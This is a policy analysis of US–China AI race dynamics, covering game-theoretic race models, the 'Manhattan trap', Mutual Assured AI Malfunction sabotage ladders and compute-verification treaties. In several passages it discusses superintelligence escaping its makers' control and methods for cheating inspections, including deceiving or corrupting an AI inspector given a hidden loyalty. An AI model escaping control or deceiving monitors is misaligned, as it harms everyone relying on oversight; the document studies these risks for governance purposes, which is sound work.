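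The dependence between the premises can also lower the overall probability. A very fast intelligence explosion makes a large lead more likely, but it may also make loss of control more likely, and loss of control would make the second premise false. Someone who gave the second premise a high probability while imagining a slow, careful project should not use the same number for a hurried one.

People find it hard to adjust the probabilities of later stages properly to account for success at earlier ones. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate who survived the first few stages was probably stronger than Silver had thought, so his chances at the later ones should have been higher. Trump won the nomination. A single result cannot refute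 a 2% forecast, but Silver later admitted that he had got it badly wrong.

A list of required steps can also understate the risk because it covers only one route. 80,000 Hours describes others, including one in which countries peacefully give an international body more power to control dangerous technology, and a totalitarian group then takes over that body. No state would need a lead in AI for that. Several autocracies could also pool their AI and dominate other countries, without any one of them having a large lead. If the five-step route had a 0.07% chance and each of these two routes had a 1% chance, the total would be about 2%, nearly 30 times the chance of the five-step route alone.

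The first two premises already cover some scenarios, such as a president using AI to overthrow democracy in a country that already has a decisive lead. Counting these as separate routes would count some cases twice. Reducing the risk from one route can also increase the risk from another. A powerful international inspectorate might stop any one state from pulling ahead, but make the captured world government that Caplan fears more likely. Anyone using these numbers to judge such a policy would have to estimate both effects.

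## How fear of a rival's victory pushes countries to race

A government may act on the fear that another state will rule the world through AI even if it thinks this unlikely, because losing its independence would be so bad. Its rival can reason the same way. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond with steps of their own. Even if neither side wanted to dominate anyone, this could start a race, in which a state sets its AI policy mainly to reach some capability before its rivals.

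Fear of a rival has driven a race before, even though only one country was a serious competitor. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. The project continued, and historians know of only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, who left it for reasons of conscience.

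### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models for this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, even though both would be better off if both stayed silent.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt whichever animal he expects the other to hunt. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who keeps his word, so they can cooperate if they trust each other enough.

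Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI development is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing see in it. They start with the payoffs these advocates seem to have in mind, where higher numbers are better for a state, and change one number at a time.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Being left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
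| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is less decisive than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, a state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. It should therefore race in either case, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 makes the race worse for both states, but each should still race because 1 is better than 0.

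The doubts about whether a lead is decisive reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A state certain that its rival would hold back would now have no reason to race. But if it had any doubt about that, it would race, because racing could not leave it worse off and might leave it better off. Only the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, produces a stag hunt.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on that 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the number by arguing that cooperation could make AI safer and build trust between the countries. Someone who expects very little from an agreement with China would leave it at 3 and still want to race. When the danger of racing goes up, the tables also leave the payoffs unchanged for the case where only one state races, although a state with no competitors can lose control of its AI too. Lowering the racer's payoff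 to reflect that risk would strengthen the case for restraint, while lowering the payoff of the state left behind would weaken it.

### What fear does to the calculation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoff numbers means much. The sizes start to matter when a state is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and being left behind at 0. If the chance that the rival races is p, racing is worth 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 − p, on average, and holding back is worth 3 × (1 − p), or 3 − 3p. Racing is better if p is more than 1/2.

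Now suppose the government comes to believe that a victorious rival would watch and punish its citizens for generations, so that being left behind is worth −4. Holding back is then worth 3 − 7p, and racing is better if p is more than 1/6. Although the rival is no more likely to race than before, the government now needs to be more than five-sixths sure of the rival's restraint before it can hold back, up from a little over half.

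If two governments with these payoffs each saw a 20% chance that the other would race, both would race. Each would get 1 instead of 3, and each would conclude from the other's racing that its suspicions had been right.

More generally, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is what a state loses by racing against a rival that holds back, and b is what it saves by racing against a rival that races. Fear of domination increases b and so lowers the threshold, but fear of losing control of AI can reduce b and raise it. If the danger of mutual racing reduced its value to −3, slightly better than the −4 for being left behind, the threshold would go back up to 1/2. If mutual racing were worse than −4, the state should hold back whatever its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but leave this out of their tables.

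### Speed against safety

A state that decides to race must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

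A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any more careful than that, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader therefore has only a 30% chance of avoiding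 disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 60%.

The table gives the overall risk of disaster, worked out from the model's formulas with μ set at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
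| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity always increases the risk. Adding competitors usually does too, but not if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

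Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams take the fewest risks when they know no one's capability, not even their own. Once they learn where they stand, a weak team knows it must take risks to have a chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. But at an enmity of 0.5, the table shows a lower risk when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own.

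These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a country's enmity or its value of μ. The model also makes the strong assumption that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other, punish anyone or make a deal. Another strong assumption is that no disaster, not even extinction, is worse than the victory of the most hated rival.

### What later models change

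*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss of control is worth −C, where C can be much more than 1. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. In the simplified case where a state is sure to finish first if it races, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, which is negative when C is above about 5.7.

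The full model also includes the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Different values of the model's variables lead to four situations.

| Situation | Leader | Follower | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear disaster more than losing |
| Trust | Does what it expects the follower to do | Does what it expects the leader to do | Both prefer a shared pause but fear that the other will cheat |
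| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader feels secure, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear the other's victory more than disaster |

Preemption is most likely when the two sides are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is more uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues base the rough 15% figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but those surveys did not cover how much a race would add to the danger.

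*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that competitors choose only once. Its two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, but AI can advance faster. If the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of what is safe, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Whether the companies race depends on how high the risk of disaster from racing is. If it is low, they race. If it is high, racing cannot last, because the leader would rather stop and wait for safety research to catch up. In between, either racing or staying within safe limits can last, depending on what each company expects of the other, as in a stag hunt. As a rough illustration, suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies developed AI at full speed and by 10% if both stayed within safe limits.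 If the risk from racing is constant, the two companies do better by staying within safe limits once that risk exceeds 10% a year, which is the growth they give up, but each might still race if it expected the other to.

Their model also leads to a different conclusion about information, which is that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If companies can develop models in secret for a while before releasing them, a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues could not have found this, because no one in their model can respond to what others do. Both results can be true, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind is tempted to take risks, but has less reason to cheat if the rival would quickly notice. Inspectors who could confirm that a project had paused without revealing how advanced it was might provide most of the benefit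 of transparency with less of the harm.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, though, the race never ends. A company that falls behind earns less but stays in business, and it can catch up whenever the leader pauses. A government that fears permanent foreign rule expects no second chance if it loses, so it has more reason to race than either company in the model.

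### The Manhattan trap

Arguments for racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and show that it also makes racing extremely dangerous, a problem they call the Manhattan trap.

Loss of control is the clearest example. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it, so if it escaped control, its makers would have no defence. Losing control would also be more likely if superintelligence improved too fast for rivals to catch up. Methods of control that worked on one version might fail on a far more capable version weeks later, before researchers had time to develop new ones. A race would make this worse by giving each state a reason to move researchers and computing power from safety to capability.

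Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a government that will not stop whatever they show. Even if researchers solved the technical problem, other dangers would remain, such as deliberate misuse, war, or a gradual transfer of power to machines as companies and governments try to keep up with each other. If there were five independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

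Advocates of racing reply that researchers may need very advanced AI to learn how to control it, both as something to study and as an assistant. In that case, slowing AI progress would also slow safety progress. This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would be useful if researchers had only today's models to work with, but it does much less to justify replacing each model with a more dangerous one before anyone has studied the current one properly.

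Another answer is that a big lead can give a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to spend longer on safety at the critical moment. The rule in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions. But Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the American government wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a comfortable lead would last, because a rival that saw it was clearly losing might steal the technology or attack.

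Their last argument is that an American victory could end democracy in the United States, even though advocates of that victory usually want to protect democracy. The few people who controlled a decisive AI could use it to take over the country.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think both countries would much prefer that neither built superintelligence. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. By the formula above, a state with these payoffs should race only if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is above 8/9. They conclude that an agreement could work even with imperfect inspections.

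Yet they also describe a case in which a state would rationally go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. Since 20% is more than 10%, a government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead.

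This calculation assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States stopped, there would be a 2% chance of a loss of control and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Stopping would then be the better choice if a loss of control were more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Many people would say that the end of humanity is far worse than that. During the Manhattan Project, scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. But during the Cold War, people also said "better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit chance of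 losing control rather than fall behind.

### If the other side races anyway

The most common objection to restraint is that one side's restraint does not bind the other. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, replied that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the think tank pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion.

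If China were going to race regardless of what the United States did, the world would face most of the dangers of a race even if the United States stayed out. An American project would then add somewhat to the risk of losing control of AI and greatly reduce the chance of a Chinese victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this scenario is unrealistic, because what one country does affects what the other does. They do not say whether the United States should race if the scenario were real.

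Whether the United States does better by racing can depend on how strongly China responds to American restraint. Suppose again, with invented payoffs, that the United States gets 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. If China has an 80% chance of racing when the United States races and a 30% chance when it does not, racing is worth 1.2 to the United States and holding back is worth 2.1. If China has a 60% chance of racing in both cases, racing is worth 1.4 and holding back 1.2. But if the United States fears being left behind so much that it values that outcome at −4, holding back is worth only 0.9 even in the first case, so it would race against a rival that it could probably have persuaded to stop.

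The two governments may also see the danger differently. Katzke and Futerman assume that both are rational and well informed, and so understand that racing could destroy them. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss loss of control as science fiction, since nobody has ever dealt with a superintelligence. If American leaders took the danger seriously and Chinese leaders did not, the United States would be in a stag hunt while China thought it was in a prisoner's dilemma. China would then race even if it fully trusted the United States to hold back. An agreement would first require convincing Beijing of the danger, or Washington if the positions were reversed.

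### Is the United States racing?

American officials talk as though they are in a race. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI. In its July 2025 plan, the White House called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. His administration also cites the danger of falling behind to argue against regulating AI.

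The government's actions have been much less consistent. The commission only advises Congress, and the United States has no public programme of the kind it proposed. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research. The government also repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions, before it tightened the rules on renting chips abroad in November 2026. In June, its order to Anthropic held back a leading American company.

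In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that no race to AGI was under way. They pointed out that governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI, that researchers still moved between the leading labs and between countries, and that companies let anyone download many of their best models. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, kept its bomb designs secret.

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of staying ahead of China in technology generally. A government can pursue the older policy by training engineers, selling American software abroad and helping companies use AI, without rushing to build a system that nobody knows how to control. Much of what American officials describe as winning fits the older policy at least as well as it fits a race to superintelligence.

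Private companies are racing each other with far more money than the government spends. An official in Beijing who sees OpenAI and Anthropic trying to build superintelligence, and hears the president promise that America will win, may not care that the companies are trying to beat each other rather than China. The United States could therefore frighten China into racing without deciding to race. Most Americans do not seem to want a race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

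### Is China racing?

China's government wants to lead in AI, and a 2017 national plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its policies have put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy than on building the most powerful model. In August 2025, the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers areas such as industry, science, health care and public services. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models a year behind the best.

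Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, examined public statements, investment and the concentration of resources, and found no support in any of them for the idea that China is racing to AGI.

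Some Chinese companies have greater ambitions. Wu has openly described superintelligence as Alibaba's goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company exists to build AGI. A company's ambitions are not the same as its government's in either China or America, but the Chinese government has more power than the American government to take over a company's project if it decides it wants one.

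It is also hard to tell whether China is holding back by choice. Its labs have far less computing power than American labs, so even a government that badly wanted superintelligence might spend less on it and concentrate on using weaker models. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which a state hoping for a monopoly would presumably forbid. But a country that is behind can gain customers and outside help this way, and might stop giving models away once it took the lead.

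A secret project is also possible, though Katzke and Futerman think one large enough to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide. China is therefore unlikely to be close to superintelligence without anyone knowing. But the difficulty of hiding a project is much weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders plan to do in five years, or what they would do if they thought the United States was about to win.

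The available evidence does not establish that China is racing to build superintelligence. How much this should reassure an American government depends on how much it fears a Chinese victory. The greater its fear, the lower the probability of a Chinese race needed to give it reason to race too. A government that puts that probability at 30% has reason to hold back if its threshold is 1/2, but to race if its threshold is 1/6.

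### Who promoted the idea of a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and report that much of the lobbying has come from the technology industry. They also cite a 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race.

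A company that persuades its government that the country is in a race can hope for fewer rules, more public money and help against foreign competitors. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI told the US government that restricting the use of copyrighted material to train AI would damage America's chances against China. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, published an essay calling a Chinese victory the greatest risk AI poses. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

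The companies do not all want the same policies, though. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, are on opposite sides over chip controls. People can sincerely hold a belief that would profit them, and Rendall and colleagues think some of those promoting the race probably do. The companies have not always argued for speed, either. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

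Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the story's origin also does not settle whether the story is true, because a company can exaggerate a real threat. But it is a good reason to ask for evidence from people with no commercial interest in AI. Governments depend heavily on AI companies for information about AI, and Rendall and colleagues compare this to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

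They also warn that China may feel it has to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. The "missile gap" shows how this can happen. In the late 1950s, American politicians, air force officers and arms manufacturers claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built about 1,000 more. Partly in response, the Soviet Union built even faster, and by 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

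## What could weaken the incentive to race

A government has less reason to race if it is confident that its rival will not win either. That confidence might come from deterrence, meaning the government's own ability to wreck the rival's project, or from an agreement it can verify. Slowing the race temporarily is not enough, because the fear of living under another state's AI will return whenever a government thinks its rival could pull ahead and win before anyone could respond.

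### Mutual sabotage

The best-known proposal for deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares it to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if a state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it is finished. They have a reason to do so whether or not they expect the state to keep control of its AI, because if it does, it can subdue them, and if it doesn't, the AI endangers everyone. According to the paper, this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, without any treaty.

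They set out a ladder of increasingly hostile steps.

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on AI developers' messages, phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, secretly spoil training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Hack data centres or their power plants, delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
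| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

A state would find it hard to protect its AI project from attack. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

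Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, so a country's missiles can deter an attack without being able to stop it. MAIM works mainly by denial, so it depends much more on whether rivals can detect a dangerous project and successfully sabotage it. If they can, a country that is behind does not need to catch up, because sabotaging the leader's project is much easier than building a superintelligence. But Kenya or Indonesia probably could not do even that, and would have to hope that the great powers kept each other in check.

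### Seeing a bid in time

Satellite images can show where a rival's data centres are, but not what the chips inside are doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

There is also no obvious moment when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing the next generation. Companies are approaching this gradually. According to IFP, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that they could fully automate AI research by 2028. A rival that planned to attack at the first sign of automation would have to attack now, but if it waited for proof, it might be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion could fit ten years of progress into one, in which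 case a three-month-old intelligence report would miss as much progress as previously took two and a half years.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. If both sides agreed in advance on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, each would at least know what the other would treat as a bid for dominance.

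Better information requires more spying. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states hack the phones and workplace chats of AI developers and collect information on what individual scientists are doing. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and lead researchers. MAIM would therefore use some of the methods of a global surveillance regime to prevent one, but on far fewer people and with the rival states all watching each other.

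### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges around 2010 by making them spin at the wrong speeds. Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

An AI project might recover even faster. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they notice an attack within a day, they can return to the previous day's copy. Unnoticed sabotage does more damage, and Hendrycks and colleagues think training is unpredictable enough to hide it. But while such sabotage may delay the project, it will not discourage the state from starting another, because the state does not know it was attacked.

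Suppose each attempt at sabotage has a 50% chance of working, and each success sets the leader back two months. Erasing the current seven-month American lead would take about seven attempts, and the United States would learn from each one it discovered. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, the leader's own systems would make each attempt harder.

Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and cite conflicting views from Hendrycks, Abecassis and three RAND researchers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against the strategy in their 2025 post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Destroying the data centres would set a project back much further than a cyberattack, but if the United States or China did this to the other, it would be bombing a nuclear power.

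### When a state would attack first

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be in a weaker position later. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney on this point, and a 2025 RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are also unlikely to start a war over it.

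On the other hand, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A simple formula shows why. Let d be the chance that the rival will dominate if nobody stops it, r the share of that danger an attack would remove, and w the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If nuclear war is k times as bad as domination, an attack makes sense only if d × r is greater than k × w.

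Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war is twice as bad as domination and that an attack would halve the chance of domination. If the rival has a 10% chance of dominating, attacking makes sense only if the risk of nuclear war is below 2.5%. If the chance of domination is 80%, that limit rises to 20%. An attack that only delays the rival removes less of the danger, so it justifies less risk. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, preventive war is more plausible when a rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

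Past cases suggest that governments usually hold back from attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons or soon will be able to. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

The leading state might ignore the threat of attack, especially if it sought less than total domination. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals in other ways while those weapons still worked. China might risk war to prevent the first but probably not the second. Subnuclear dominance could still be enough for a state to monitor and punish people abroad.

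MAIM could also make the leading country hurry. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to work in secret and finish before its rivals are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce this danger by making each step of escalation clear to both sides, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They model the last idea on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and they do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

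Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. MAIM gives a government that trusts its spies and hackers less reason to fear foreign rule, but a new reason to fear attack. The government's safety also depends on guesses about what is happening inside other countries' data centres. Inspections would reduce the guesswork, but both sides would have to agree to them.

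### What an agreement would check

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. An agreement would therefore need ways for each side to check that the other is obeying it. Compute is the obvious thing to check, because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, which are physical objects that few factories can make.

MIRI's governance team drafted a detailed treaty in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitored every computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Training leading models already takes far more than 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would halt progress at the frontier.

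The two limits are consistent, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the computation limit if each managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The 140,000 chips that smugglers probably brought into China in 2024 could reach it in about five hours if they were all H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to know where nearly all the chips were.

They would also have to know what the chips were doing. IFP describes four methods.

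| Method | What it involves | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices measure things such as power use to infer what kind of work is running | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Verification in the chip | Secure parts of the chip support claims about how someone used it | Tamper with the chip |
| Spot checks | An automatic system repeats a small sample of the work to see if the results match | Do the forbidden work elsewhere |
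| AI inspectors | A trusted AI examines secret records and reports only whether the site broke the rules | Deceive or corrupt the AI |

Spot checks can detect even rare violations. If a fraction f of a data centre's jobs break the rules and inspectors repeat n jobs at random, their chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the jobs are forbidden, repeating 300 gives them a 95% chance. But inspectors can't check a data centre they don't know about, so IFP wants American intelligence agencies to search for undeclared sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and information about chip supplies.

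None of the four methods is ready. Even by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. IFP thinks a reliable agreement made today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, so an agreement meant to pace AI development could end up pausing it. To find weaknesses early, IFP proposes a competition in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught.

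Even good inspections help only if they leave enough time to respond, and a company can switch a data centre from serving customers to training a new model fairly quickly. An agreement would give more warning if it kept AI well short of the point where it could rapidly improve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch, though each side would worry that the other might misuse it.

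If the checks worked, an agreement would address the fear of foreign rule more directly than MAIM, because neither side would build an AI that could dominate the other. Countries outside the agreement would still have reason to worry, since the United States and China could use it to keep everyone else behind. MAIM and an agreement could also support each other, because inspections would make mistaken sabotage less likely and the threat of sabotage would help deter cheating.

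### Watching chips and watching people

Joint monitoring of compute would differ from the feared surveillance regime in almost every respect.

| | Joint monitoring of compute | One state's monitoring of people |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Several states, all of which also submit to it | The leading state, which exempts itself |
| What it covers | Chips, power use and training runs | Messages, movements and opinions |
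| Number of targets | Thousands of data centres | Up to eight billion people |
| What it must reveal | Whether a site is obeying the rules | Anything that makes a person look suspicious |
| Who can end it | Any major member, by leaving | The leading state |

Arms control offers some evidence about whether monitoring AI development would grow into surveillance of ordinary people. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first focused on nuclear material that countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1997, the agency approved a model agreement that let inspectors visit more places, take environmental samples and ask about research. Its monitoring grew, but each country had to accept the new powers, and the agency did not start watching ordinary people.

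One member of a joint system can use it for its own spying even if the rules never change. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections of Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

AI monitoring might spread further than nuclear monitoring. A bomb will always need a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, but the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty would have to fall as training came to need fewer chips. The draft would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. To enforce that, inspectors would have to know what scientists were working on, which would bring the treaty much closer to monitoring people.

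The main safeguard in these proposals is equipment that collects very little data. IFP's meters would record a few measurements without revealing what the data centre was computing, and its AI inspectors would wipe their memories after giving a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues note that human inspectors, by contrast, might learn or leak secrets. A device that measures only electricity cannot read anyone's messages, even if a future government wants it to, so it protects privacy better than a legal promise not to look.

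An AI inspector is riskier, because whoever trained it could give it a hidden loyalty. Both sides would need to examine the inspector and control exactly what information left the building. These safeguards would do little to limit how much research is monitored, because finding out what scientists are working on means reading their messages or asking them and their colleagues.

### Calls to slow down

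In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should therefore create the option of slowing it down.

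IFP found some support for the first claim, including a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. IFP considers the dangers plausible but hard to measure, and thinks the value of pacing depends on how governments do it. It favors setting thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, companies would have incentives to move chips and researchers into safety work and into wider use of existing AI. Even then, progress might be much faster than today.

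In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, Amodei argues that if democracies slow down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If the United States has a seven-month lead and halves its speed while China continues as before, the lead will be gone in 14 months. That would take longer if China depends heavily on copying American models.

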